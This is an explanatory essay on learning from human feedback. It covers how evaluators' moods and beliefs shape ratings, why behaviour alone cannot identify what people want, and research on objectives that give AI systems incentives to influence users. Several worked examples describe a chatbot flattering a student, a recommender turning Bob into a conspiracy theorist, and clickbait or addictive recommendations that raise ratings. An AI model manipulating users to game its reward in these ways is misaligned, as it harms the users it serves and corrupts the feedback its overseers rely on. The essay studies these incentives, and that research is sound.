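If a mood's effect on an evaluator's feedback is noise, the developer should estimate what she would have said in a calmer mood and train on that. This is reasonable when the feeling has nothing to do with the answers, such as when an evaluator marks everything down because her train was late. It is much less reasonable when the feeling is about what she is judging. In the childbirth study, treating the women's requests during labour as noise would mean denying them pain relief because of a prediction they had made when they weren't in pain and were less informed.

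Developers are also likely to be calm when they decide which feelings to discard. Loewenstein proposes that people who decide for others tend to ignore the visceral factors those others are experiencing. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) offers an account of why people make this mistake when they try to take someone else's emotional perspective. It can lead health care providers to undertreat their patients' pain. A developer could similarly regard a frightened user's ratings as less reasonable than they are.

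If the rating is information about her welfare, it is evidence that she is suffering, and the system should look for whatever would help. That may not be the answer she rated highest, or any answer she has seen. The developer needs a view about what is good for her that goes beyond what she asks for, and could easily get it wrong. A system that aimed only to make her feel better might also deceive her.

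If the emotion is part of what she wants, the system should give her what she asks for while she feels that way, as a waiter brings food to a hungry customer without asking whether she would want it on a full stomach. This works well for mild feelings but badly for the former heroin user, who did not himself think he should be looking for the drug.

### A grieving user who prefers comfort

Suppose a woman whose husband has died of cancer asks a chatbot whether an earlier scan would have saved him. One answer is that earlier detection substantially improves the chances of survival. Another, which is false, is that nothing could have changed the outcome. She rates the accurate answer 3 out of 10 and the comforting one 9.

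She may have rated the comforting answer highly because she believed it. If so, she never chose between comfort and accuracy, and she might be angry to learn that the chatbot had made it up. Her rating would show that she now values comfort above accuracy only if she knew the answer was false and still wanted to hear it.

If the system treated her grief as noise, it would give her the survival statistics, as it would a medical student, without accounting for the fact that she has to read them tonight. Treating her grief as part of what she wants works better, if the system interprets that want correctly. She may well want gentleness and no figures yet, without wanting to be lied to. The system could truthfully tell her that nobody can know what would have happened in his case and that she acted on what she knew at the time, and offer to go into the medical details whenever she likes. This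 answer also seems best if the system treats her rating as information about her welfare, because it eases her guilt without leaving her with a belief that she may later discover is false.

The case changes if she has to decide by Friday whether to make a complaint against the hospital. She then needs the facts to get something else she wants, and a system that withheld them to spare her feelings would let her down.

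The system should also be slow to record a permanent preference. If she says she will never want to see the figures, she may be projecting tonight's grief onto the rest of her life. People often underestimate how far they will adapt to major changes. In research that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people who weren't ill predicted that quality of life on long-term dialysis would be 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients reported 0.56. She may not want the details in a year's time, but the offer should still be open.

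### A frightened user who prefers caution

Suppose a man develops a rash at night after taking a new medicine. He gives a high rating to an answer that tells him to go to hospital at once and a low rating to one that tells him to wait until morning. The trouble and expense of going to hospital count as a loss of 5, and going will spare him a harm of 100 if the reaction is dangerous. On these numbers alone, going is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 5%. Assume the true chance is 1%.

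Fear may have led him to believe that the chance is 20%. His preference for the hospital then comes from a false belief, and the system should tell him the real figure. But he may accept that figure and still be terrified. If going to hospital would also spare him a night of fear, and avoiding that is worth 6 to him, the visit has a total benefit of 7 and a cost of 5, so he is right to want to go even when he judges the risk correctly.

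Suppose he could instead ring a nurse, which costs 1 and would calm him just as well, but does nothing about the 1% risk:

| Advice | Benefit compared with waiting | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until morning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to hospital | 1 + 6 = 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Ring a nurse | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A system that discarded his fear as noise would tell him to wait, and one that took his rating at face value would send him to hospital. A system would suggest ringing a nurse only if it treated his fear as making him worse off and looked for the least burdensome way to relieve it.

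The system should still ask what frightened him before it relies on the 1% figure. Loewenstein stresses that visceral factors usually protect people, and points out how closely parents have to watch children born unable to feel pain. The man may be afraid because his throat feels tight, which he hasn't thought to mention. In that case the risk is much higher and he should get emergency help.

His rating is less useful as evidence about other people. A calm user with the same rash and the same 1% risk would gain 1 from going to hospital and lose 5. If the developer adds the frightened man's ratings to the training data without recording that he was frightened, the system may learn to send the calm user to hospital too.

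## Whether feedback can show which part changed

An evaluator picks the long answer 73% of the time on Monday and 27% of the time on Friday. By Friday, she may care less about accuracy, trust the long answer less, or be tired. A simple model of her judgement shows why her ratings fit all three explanations and what a developer would have to measure to choose between them.

### Three explanations for Friday's ratings

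Call the long answer A and the short one B, and set B's reward to 0. Let A's reward be

r(A) = w × p − c

Here w is how much she cares about accuracy, p is the probability she gives to A being right, and c is how much A's length counts against it. On Monday w is 4, p is 0.75 and c is 2. A's reward is therefore 1, and under the logistic model she picks A 73% of the time.

On Friday, A's reward is −1. A fall in p to 0.25, a fall in w to 4/3, or a rise in c to 4 would each produce this. More Friday ratings of the same kind won't show which one changed, because they would only measure the −1 more precisely.

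Suppose the developer has an expert check A and tells the evaluator that it is right. If she believes this, p becomes 1, whatever it was before, and A's reward becomes w − c. The three explanations now make different predictions. The last column shows what would happen if she knew that A was wrong, so that p was 0:

| | Picks A unverified | Picks A if she knows it is right | Picks A if she knows it is wrong |
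|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 73% | 88% | 12% |
| Friday, if she trusts A less (p = 0.25) | 27% | 88% | 12% |
| Friday, if she cares less about accuracy (w = 4/3) | 27% | 34% | 12% |
| Friday, if length is more of a burden (c = 4) | 27% | 50% | 2% |

If she has only lost trust, verification restores Monday's 88%. If she cares less about accuracy, knowing that A is accurate does little to make her choose it. With 200 comparisons, the observed share would usually fall within about 7 percentage points of the true one, close enough to distinguish 34%, 50% and 88%.

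This reasoning assumes that only one thing changed. If she picks the verified answer 50% of the time, she may be tired, or she may instead care half as much about accuracy and trust A less (w = 2, p = 0.5, c = 2). The comparison with an answer she knows to be wrong distinguishes these cases, because A's reward is then −c. She would pick it 2% of the time if she is tired and 12% of the time if she cares less about accuracy.

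With all three measurements, the developer can solve for all three unknowns. Write D for A's reward when it is unverified, D₁ for its reward when she knows it is right, and D₀ for its reward when she knows it is wrong. Then:

- c = −D₀
- w = D₁ − D₀
- p = (D − D₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

If she has also become careless, all three measured rewards shrink by the same factor. The factor cancels in the formula for p, so the developer can still recover her trust in A. But w and c will both look smaller than they are, and the developer may think she cares less about everything.

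The solution also works only if the label changes nothing except p. A tired evaluator might skim an answer if she knows an expert has checked it, which would reduce its burden from 4 to 2. She would then pick it 88% of the time, the same rate as if she were rested and had only lost trust. The developer could guard against this by asking her to read every answer in full or by timing her.

### Why watching her choices is not enough

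The test with the verified answer works because the developer has assumed how a person's wants and beliefs turn into choices. Without such an assumption, no amount of behaviour would show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. For the evaluator, this planner would produce 73% on Monday, 27% on Friday and 88% for verified answers whether she loved long answers, hated them or was indifferent to them. The result assumes that the learner already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so further observation would not help.

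They also argue that the learner can't solve this problem by favouring simpler explanations. Any explanation that fits her behaviour includes a planner and a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. A few extra lines turn that program into an absurd explanation, such as that she wants whatever she does, which is therefore nearly as short as any explanation can be. They prove this for reasonable programming languages, but argue only informally that a sensible explanation takes more information than her behaviour contains. In one of their examples, an experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would have to include how strong this bias is and why it seems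 to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Not knowing the reward function could lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that whatever policy an AI system follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss. This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including ones that no human has, so it is a poor guide to the typical loss.

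People also don't fully agree on the normative assumptions the learner needs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which people disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. But the verified-answer test assumes only that the person giving feedback usually picks what she expects to like better, and that she believes a credible label. Most people would accept both assumptions, while admitting exceptions.

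### Trading beliefs against utilities

An observer may be unable to separate a person's beliefs from her wants, even when that person reasons perfectly. In the formula for A's reward, w and p appear only as a product, so Monday's ratings of unverified answers fit w = 4 and p = 0.75 just as well as w = 6 and p = 0.5.

Decision theorists know a general version of this problem as state-dependent utility, where how much an outcome is worth depends on which state of the world occurs. Recall the woman who gives rain a 50% chance and values carrying an umbrella at 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, which gives an expected utility of 1. Now describe her differently. She gives rain a 75% chance, carrying the umbrella is worth 2 if it rains, and it is worth −2 if it doesn't:

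0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1

The second description multiplies all her utilities in the rain by 2/3 and all those in dry weather by 2, and changes the probabilities to compensate. Every action has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so they predict the same choice between any two actions.

An observer might try to measure her belief by offering her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it doesn't. If £10 is worth the same to her whether or not it rains, picking the first bet suggests that she thinks rain is more likely. But if she would need the money for a taxi in the rain, she might pick that bet even though she thinks rain is unlikely.

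The developer can infer more in the rating example by making stronger assumptions. In the logistic model, how often she picks A measures how strongly she prefers it, and the developer also assumes that w stays the same when the label changes p. An observer who saw only which answer she preferred could not solve for w, p and c, because many different values would usually give the same ranking.

### What choices over time reveal

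Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they use decisions with later consequences, such as when to replace a car, to estimate what people want. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers a reward function from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) review both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they share this problem.

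In these models, a person's choice depends on each action's total value, usually written Q. This is the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows, with later rewards counting for less. Her choices reveal only differences between Q values. If she picks action A over action B 73% of the time, A's total value is about 1 higher than B's, but this doesn't show how much of A's value comes from the immediate reward and how much from what she expects to follow.

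Suppose that reading a long answer gives a student a reward of −1 today and leaves her understanding the subject, which gives her a reward of 10 tomorrow. If tomorrow's rewards count 0.9 times as much as today's, reading has a total value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A second reward function, which gives 8 to reading itself and 0 to understanding, predicts the same choices. But if the answers become padded and no longer teach her anything, the first function predicts that she will stop reading, since reading is now worth −1, and the second predicts that she will continue. A system that had learned the second function would keep giving her padded answers.

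Some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable because there are more unknowns than her choices can determine. If there are two situations with two possible actions in each, her choices supply only two independent numbers, one choice probability for each situation. But there are four rewards to estimate, as well as her beliefs and her patience. Rawat and Rust discuss several ways to add enough information.

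One approach is to find a case in which the reward is obvious. They describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer from the direction of each serve what the players believed about their chances. An evaluator's reward is rarely so obvious, but a developer could make it so, for example by paying her a bonus each time she picks the answer that turns out to be right. If she cared only about the bonus, her choices would show which answer she thought more likely to be right.

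Another approach is to assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If A is right 75% of the time on both days, the developer would set p to 0.75 throughout and conclude that she either cares less about accuracy or is tired. If she has actually lost trust, the assumption rules out the true explanation, and the developer would predict that she will pick verified answers 34% or 50% of the time, when she would pick them 88% of the time.

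Economists also often fix the reward of one action in each situation, called an anchor. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, giving up on a story has a reward of 0, and the researchers measure each chapter's appeal against that. If a person's beliefs and patience are known, one anchor in each situation is enough to determine all the other rewards. But the model fits the data perfectly whether or not the anchor is right. An error in the anchor can appear only later, when the environment changes and the predictions fail.

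Researchers can also change the environment themselves. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that researchers can recover a person's rewards, except for a constant added to all of them, by observing her in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. For the student, this would mean observing her both when the answers teach her something and when they don't. The proof assumes that she knows how each environment works. If she hasn't noticed that the answers no longer teach her anything, she will keep reading them, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that she enjoys it.

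Some predictions don't require knowing which part changed. For example, the 27% figure is enough to forecast how often the evaluator will pick unverified long answers next Friday, if next Friday is like this one. The cause matters when the developer wants to make a change, such as adding sources to the answers, shortening the evaluator's shift, or using her ratings to train a system for other people.

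### When the learner doesn't know her state

So far the developer has known which ratings came from Monday and which from Friday. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the learner pools ratings from different cognitive states without a record of the states, it ranks the answers by Borda count. They also showed that this ranking agrees with the person's average reward across her states if the hidden state adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, independently of the others. Tiredness breaks this condition if it lowers the ratings of long answers in particular.

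Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 by seeing this information and 20% gain 20. Showing it produces an average gain of 3.2, but users prefer it in only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The same could happen with a single user who is frightened one day in five and badly needs an emergency number on those days.

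No learner could recover the average from comparisons alone. Suppose an evaluator is rested for 60% of her comparisons and tired for the rest, and always picks the answer she prefers at the time. When she is rested, the long answer is worth 1 more to her than the short one. When she is tired, the short answer is worth more, by 1 in the first case and by 10 in the second. The long answer wins 60% of the time in both cases, but its average advantage is 0.2 in the first and −3.4 in the second. A learner given only the winners must rank the answers the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited data.

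The learner can at least estimate how much hidden context affects the rewards. One method estimates a range of rewards for each answer and produces a figure called r², the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between the answers themselves. The rest comes from hidden context. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 when raters judged only helpfulness and 0.77 when they judged only harmlessness. Combining the two datasets without labeling which was which lowered it to 0.53.

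The fall is more informative than the figures, because a second version of the method gave 0.63 instead of 0.89 for the same helpfulness data. The size of the hidden share therefore depends on the model used. Neither version shows what the hidden context is. A low r² for our evaluator could come from tiredness, distrust or a change in what she cares about, and the developer would still need something like the verified answer to find out which.

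### Inferring biases and wants together

A learner can consider many possible combinations of wants, beliefs and biases and compute which ones make the observed behaviour likely, instead of assuming that people choose well apart from random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. Each candidate explanation specifies how much the person likes each restaurant, what she believes about them, how impatient she is, whether she foresees her own impatience, and how often she acts at random.

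Impatience here means hyperbolic discounting, in which something d steps away is worth 1 / (1 + k × d) of its full value. The larger k is, the more impatient the person. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and is three steps away, and a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 10 and is five steps away. At the start the doughnut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal for 10/6 = 1.67, so she sets off for the cafe. When she reaches the doughnut shop three steps later, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal, still two steps away, counts for 3.33, so she goes in. The values 6 and 10 stayed the same throughout, though an onlooker might say that her preference changed on the way.

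In one test by Evans and colleagues, the program was given data on a person who chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. It calculated a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, because her route suggested that she had been heading there and had given in to temptation. A learner that allowed only for random error would infer that she preferred doughnuts. The 0.59 is only slightly above even odds, and it depends on the probability the program initially assigns to people behaving very randomly. When Evans and colleagues lowered that initial probability, the probability that she preferred the cafe rose.

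Allowing for false beliefs makes more explanations possible. In another test, a person takes a long route to the cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. The program keeps both possibilities. If it infers that she was probably confident the shop was open, it also infers that she likes noodles, but her route is no evidence either way if she knew the shop was closed.

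Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, after showing them earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the cafe. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. This suggests that the program's inferences resemble ordinary human judgement. It doesn't show that the inferences are right, since people probably made the same assumptions about temptation that were built into the program.

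A more ambitious approach is to learn the biases from data without listing them in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an attempt that starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who errs systematically. They call it a promising first try. The method doesn't contradict their theorem, because starting near rationality is an assumption about people. If the evaluator's behaviour is far from rational, the adjustment could produce the wrong planner, which would make the estimate of what she wants wrong too.

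If the learner already knows the goal, it can concentrate on what the person believes. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models someone who acts sensibly on a faulty memory, like a person who looks for her phone in odd places because she has forgotten where she last used it. In the simulated task, the user sees an object at the start of a maze and must remember it to walk to the matching exit. The learner keeps a list of possible memory limits and, for each one, a list of things the user might currently remember. After every step, it gives more weight to the combinations that would have made that step likely.

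The learner found the correct memory limit within 100 steps. But the users were simulated, and the learner knew the maze, the task and the general form of forgetting. As with the tennis players, the learner could attribute mistakes to beliefs because the goal was fixed. If the user might also have preferred the wrong exit, a wrong turn would no longer be clear evidence of forgetting.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), models people as planning further ahead in some situations than in others. In a simulated road-crossing task, for example, someone might think ten steps ahead when the road is clear and only two when a car is close. The method trains several policies with different planning depths on the same reward function, then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

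This improved predictions of what people did next. For 52 people crossing a road, the model's most likely action was correct 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes people plan without a limit. For 47 people overtaking on a motorway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The researchers tested both methods on episodes kept out of training, so the improvement isn't just due to a more flexible model memorising its data.

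Kim and colleagues built a single reward function into their method, so their results don't show that people's wants stayed the same while their foresight changed. They acknowledge that different combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour. They also found that measures based on the inferred planning depth correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness. These reports are useful because they are separate from the choices, but an anxious person may also dislike risk more, which would be a difference in what she wants.

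### Asking the evaluator what she believes

It may be simpler for the developer to ask the evaluator how likely she thinks it is that A is right. If she says 75% on Monday and 25% on Friday, the developer has a direct estimate of p on both days. These estimates could miss a change in p, though, because people's reports of their beliefs may not change when their beliefs do.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. In each of 30 rounds, a person saw the AI system's answer, decided whether to use it, and found out whether it was correct. They then reported, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the system was to be correct in future. The report did not change in 67.3% of the 7,200 rounds, and it changed by less than five points, or not at all,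 in 76.4%.

Some people may have learned nothing from a round, but others may have changed their minds slightly and rounded their answer. Suppose someone believes the system is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get 14 of 20 earlier answers right. Under Biswas and colleagues' benchmark rule, one more correct answer should raise her estimate to 15/21, or 71.4%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 14/21, or 66.7%. If she reports to the nearest ten, she will say 70 in both cases, even though she has updated her belief exactly as the rule prescribes. People may also leave the slider where it was because they are tired or want to finish.

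Unchanged reports also lower the average. Across all rounds, reports moved about half as far as the benchmark recommended (a slope of 0.494). In the rounds where the report changed, they moved almost the full amount (0.949). Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that people always learn cautiously. But the second figure doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly, because it leaves out every round in which the report stayed the same. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat it as a description of the reports, not as a measurement of how people learn.

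The reports still contain some information. They were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected, and they would probably show a large loss of trust more often than a small one. Rounding to the nearest ten can't hide a fall in trust from 75% to 25%, but an evaluator who never moves the slider will report no change even then.

Comparing her report with her choices can expose this kind of error. Suppose the evaluator says on Friday that she still trusts A 75%, but she picks it 27% of the time when it is unverified and 88% of the time when she knows it is right. If her report is accurate, she must now care three times as much about accuracy as on Monday (w = 12) and find length five times as burdensome (c = 10). More likely, her trust fell and her report didn't show it. The developer can check by offering her a long answer that she knows is wrong. She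 should almost never pick it if her report is accurate, and should pick it about 12% of the time if she has only lost trust.

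## What each model encourages an AI system to influence

Suppose the evaluator lost trust in long answers between Monday and Friday because the chatbot kept telling her that short ones are more reliable. If the chatbot writes better short answers than long ones, her ratings will rise. Training that rewards high ratings therefore encourages the chatbot to make such claims. Whether the developer counts them as influence depends on which changes in the evaluator the developer's model includes.

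### Influence compared with doing nothing

People change even without an AI system, so to decide whether a system has influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues compare how she changes with how she would have changed if the system had done nothing at every step. They call this baseline the natural reward evolution. It consists of the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states under a policy of inaction. A policy influences her if it changes any of these probabilities.

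A training objective has an influence incentive when every optimal policy under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves her to change as she would have anyway, the objective has no influence incentive by this definition, although training might still produce an optimal policy that influences her.

This definition includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happens to change people. The objective then has an influence incentive, although changing people does not raise the score. Other researchers use a narrower definition that covers only cases where control over the person would help the system score higher. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because side effects can also do harm.

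It is often unclear what counts as inaction. A chatbot can stay silent, but a news site has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the system's actions differently in the two states:

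| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and that training scores each step by the state he is in when the step begins. Doing nothing earns 10 every time. Showing conspiracy theories costs 100 at the first step, but from then on influenced Bob is doing the scoring, and each further step earns 100:

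| Number of steps | Doing nothing throughout | Showing conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

The best policy is to leave Bob alone if there are two steps, but to turn him into a conspiracy theorist if there are three. Mixed policies do worse. For example, waiting for one step and then showing conspiracy theories twice earns only 10. Since every best policy over three steps influences Bob, the objective has an influence incentive.

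A stronger objection from natural Bob would only delay this. If he scored the conspiracy theories at −1,000 instead of −100, doing nothing would be best for up to 12 steps, but at 13 steps doing nothing would score 130 and influence would score 200. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states, where the change is permanent and the result of every action is certain. If the long-run average score per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, this objective always favours influence once the system plans far enough ahead.

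Bob's higher score as a conspiracy theorist, 100 a step instead of 10, shows that he is better off only if a point means the same to both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues note that such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves are contested. One could ask natural Bob to take the number of steps into account and object strongly enough to prevent the change, but influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep escalating forever.

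Another example makes this objective look worse. Suppose a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in another. Starting from the first state, three steps of inaction earn 15, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore chooses influence, even though the person prefers inaction in both states, because the person scores both actions higher in the second state.

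### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare this objective, which they call real-time reward, with seven others. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state. The system plans three steps ahead, except under myopic reward.

| Objective | Whose standard applies | What happens to Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | He becomes a conspiracy theorist | It rewards moving people into states that give higher scores. |
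| Final reward | The person at the end | He becomes a conspiracy theorist | It ignores every objection the person had before the system changed them. |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system leaves him alone | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown. |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | The system leaves him alone | It gives no credit for improvements that only the system could bring about, and can still favour harmful influence. |
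| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not influence them | The system leaves him alone | It rules out helpful influence along with harmful influence. |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The system leaves him alone | It takes quick gains whose costs come later. |
| Privileged reward | One state that the developer considers correct | It depends on the state chosen | The developer may choose the wrong state. |
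| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | The system leaves him alone | It often permits nothing except doing nothing. |

An objective that gives the system no reason to influence Bob in his natural state may give it one if he is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts. Under the initial reward objective, the system is then rewarded for showing him conspiracy theories at every step, because that is what he wants at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They count it as influence, even though Bob stays the same, because he would have returned to his natural state if the system had done nothing.

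Initial reward uses the standard of a person's initial state, but it can also encourage an AI system to move the person out of that state. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He would never try on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he became a poet, he would hate it and score each further step at −10. His initial standard still favors making him a poet and keeping him one. Natural shifts reward favors the same actions, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

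In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This is a complete success by his original standard, with the score rising from −1 to 0, but it scores −5 by the standard he has once he is anxious.

A system with a short planning horizon can miss the later losses from influencing a user as well as the later gains. Myopic reward, which stops the system from planning ahead, therefore may not be safer, even though Bob was safe over one or two steps. Suppose an honest headline earns 2 and a clickbait headline earns 3, but after a reader falls for clickbait, each later article earns only 1. A system that looks one day ahead will choose clickbait, while one that plans for a week will show honest headlines until the last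 day, when losing the reader's trust can no longer reduce its later reward. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes more time.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system looked only one choice ahead, but its prediction included the effects of that choice on later ones. Carroll and colleagues show that if a developer keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that long-term planning would have produced.

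ParetoUD is their own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable, which means that a policy scores at least as well as doing nothing by the standard of every state the person could reach. Among these policies, the system must choose one that can't be improved by one state's standard without being made worse by another's. This can allow influence. If Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and would consider being stuck the worst outcome whichever career she took up, the system may persuade her towards either.

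Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she scores them at −100 and 100. These are the same scores as in Bob's case, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, although Carroll and colleagues point out that nudging her could be paternalistic. The scores don't capture that Bob would acquire false beliefs, while Diana would only stop being tired.

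### Flattery under the preference-only model

All eight objectives depend on what the developer includes in the person's state. If that state contains only fundamental preferences, the system counts as influencing her only when it changes what she wants for its own sake.

Suppose a student shows a chatbot her application essay for a writing course. The essay deserves 4 out of 10, and she thinks it deserves 6. If the chatbot calls the essay brilliant, she will think it deserves 9 and rate the reply 9. If the chatbot explains what is wrong with the essay, she will learn that it deserves 4 and rate the reply 5. Neither reply changes how much she wants a place on the course, so a developer who uses the preference-only model will find no influence in either case, and the flattering reply has the higher rating.

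A penalty for changing her preferences wouldn't help, since neither reply changes them. It could even do harm, because if it stops a system from raising its ratings by changing what people want, further training will favour whatever other methods work. Changing someone's fundamental preferences usually takes a long time, while a single reply can change their mood or give them a false belief. So the preference-only model probably misses the easiest kinds of influence for a chatbot.

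A developer who treats every change in ratings as a change of preference could make the effect last. If the student starts to rate criticism lower because she thinks her work is brilliant, the system will learn to stop offering it, and she will be less likely to find out she was wrong.

The preference-only model does cover one important case well. If the chatbot gradually persuades her to care about pleasing sentences rather than whether her argument holds up, her preferences have changed, and the developer can compare them with how they would have developed anyway.

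### Honest teaching under the whole-state model

In the whole-state model, both the flattering reply and the honest reply are influence. The flattering reply changes what the student believes about her essay and probably how she feels. After the honest reply, she thinks the essay deserves 4 instead of 6. Constrained real-time reward forbids both replies and anything else that would teach her something she wouldn't have learned without the system.

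Penalising influence in proportion to its size doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the system loses k points for each point by which it changes her opinion of the essay, and that saying nothing earns 0:

| Reply | Rating | Change in her opinion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 9 | 3 | 9 − 3k |
| Honest criticism | 5 | 2 | 5 − 2k |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flattery scores highest if k is below 3, and silence does if k is above 3. Honest criticism never scores highest with these numbers, though it might with others. The penalty always lowers its score, and does so most when the person is most mistaken, because she then has the most to learn.

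Measuring influence against inaction also fails to count harmful silence as influence. If the chatbot notices that the student has misread the application deadline and says nothing, she goes on believing what she would have believed without the chatbot, so by this definition it hasn't influenced her.

Carroll and colleagues accept some influence, pointing out that changing the person may be the main purpose of a tutor or therapy chatbot. Their definition doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, and with a broad state variable it applies to nearly everything a useful chatbot does. The whole-state model is therefore more useful as a warning than as a basis for prohibiting influence. It gives developers a reason to check whether higher ratings came from changes in beliefs or moods, and the preference-only model does not.

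This breadth also changes how to interpret ordinary RLHF. Carroll and colleagues compare it to final reward, because an evaluator usually reads a whole answer before she judges it, so every sentence can affect her state when she does. An answer can win her approval by being good, but also by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They admit that it is a stretch to say that someone's preferences change while she reads one answer. It is much more plausible that her beliefs and feelings change.

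### A veto for every mood and false belief

ParetoUD may not avoid the problem with honest teaching. It allows influence only if the influence is acceptable by the standards of every reachable state. In the whole-state model, those states include moods and false beliefs, so influence can be ruled out because it is unacceptable by the standards of just one of them. Carroll and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which is inferred from their definitions and from a remark in their appendix that each extra cognitive state adds another standard by which a policy must do at least as well as inaction.

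Suppose the system could also show Bob an article about how conspiracy theories spread. Natural Bob finds it interesting and scores it at 20, above the 10 he gives inaction. Influenced Bob would be furious and would score it at −200, below his −100 for inaction. ParetoUD therefore forbids the article, even if Bob has never seen a conspiracy theory and the system never shows him one, because a state counts as reachable if any policy could lead to it, including one nobody would ever use.

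The better a system is at deceiving people, the more deluded states it could put them in, and any one of these states can be enough for ParetoUD to rule out something helpful. If a chatbot became better at lying, ParetoUD could therefore allow it to say fewer true things.

There are fewer vetoes under the preference-only model. If influenced Bob differs from natural Bob only in what he believes, they have the same fundamental preferences, so his anger at the article doesn't count separately. But for the same reason, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist doesn't count as influence under this model.

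A developer could try to keep the whole-state model but exclude states that rest on deception or passing moods. This would save the article, but the developer would have to decide which states are unreliable, a decision ParetoUD was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Recommenders that change what people want

The clearest early evidence about preferences comes from simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated people whose preferences shift as they choose from a recommender's lists of items. They recognised that recommenders also affect moods and beliefs, but explicitly modelled only preferences.

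A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. One that looked only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree. For comparison, the researchers gave users random recommendations to estimate how preferences would have developed "naturally". These preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

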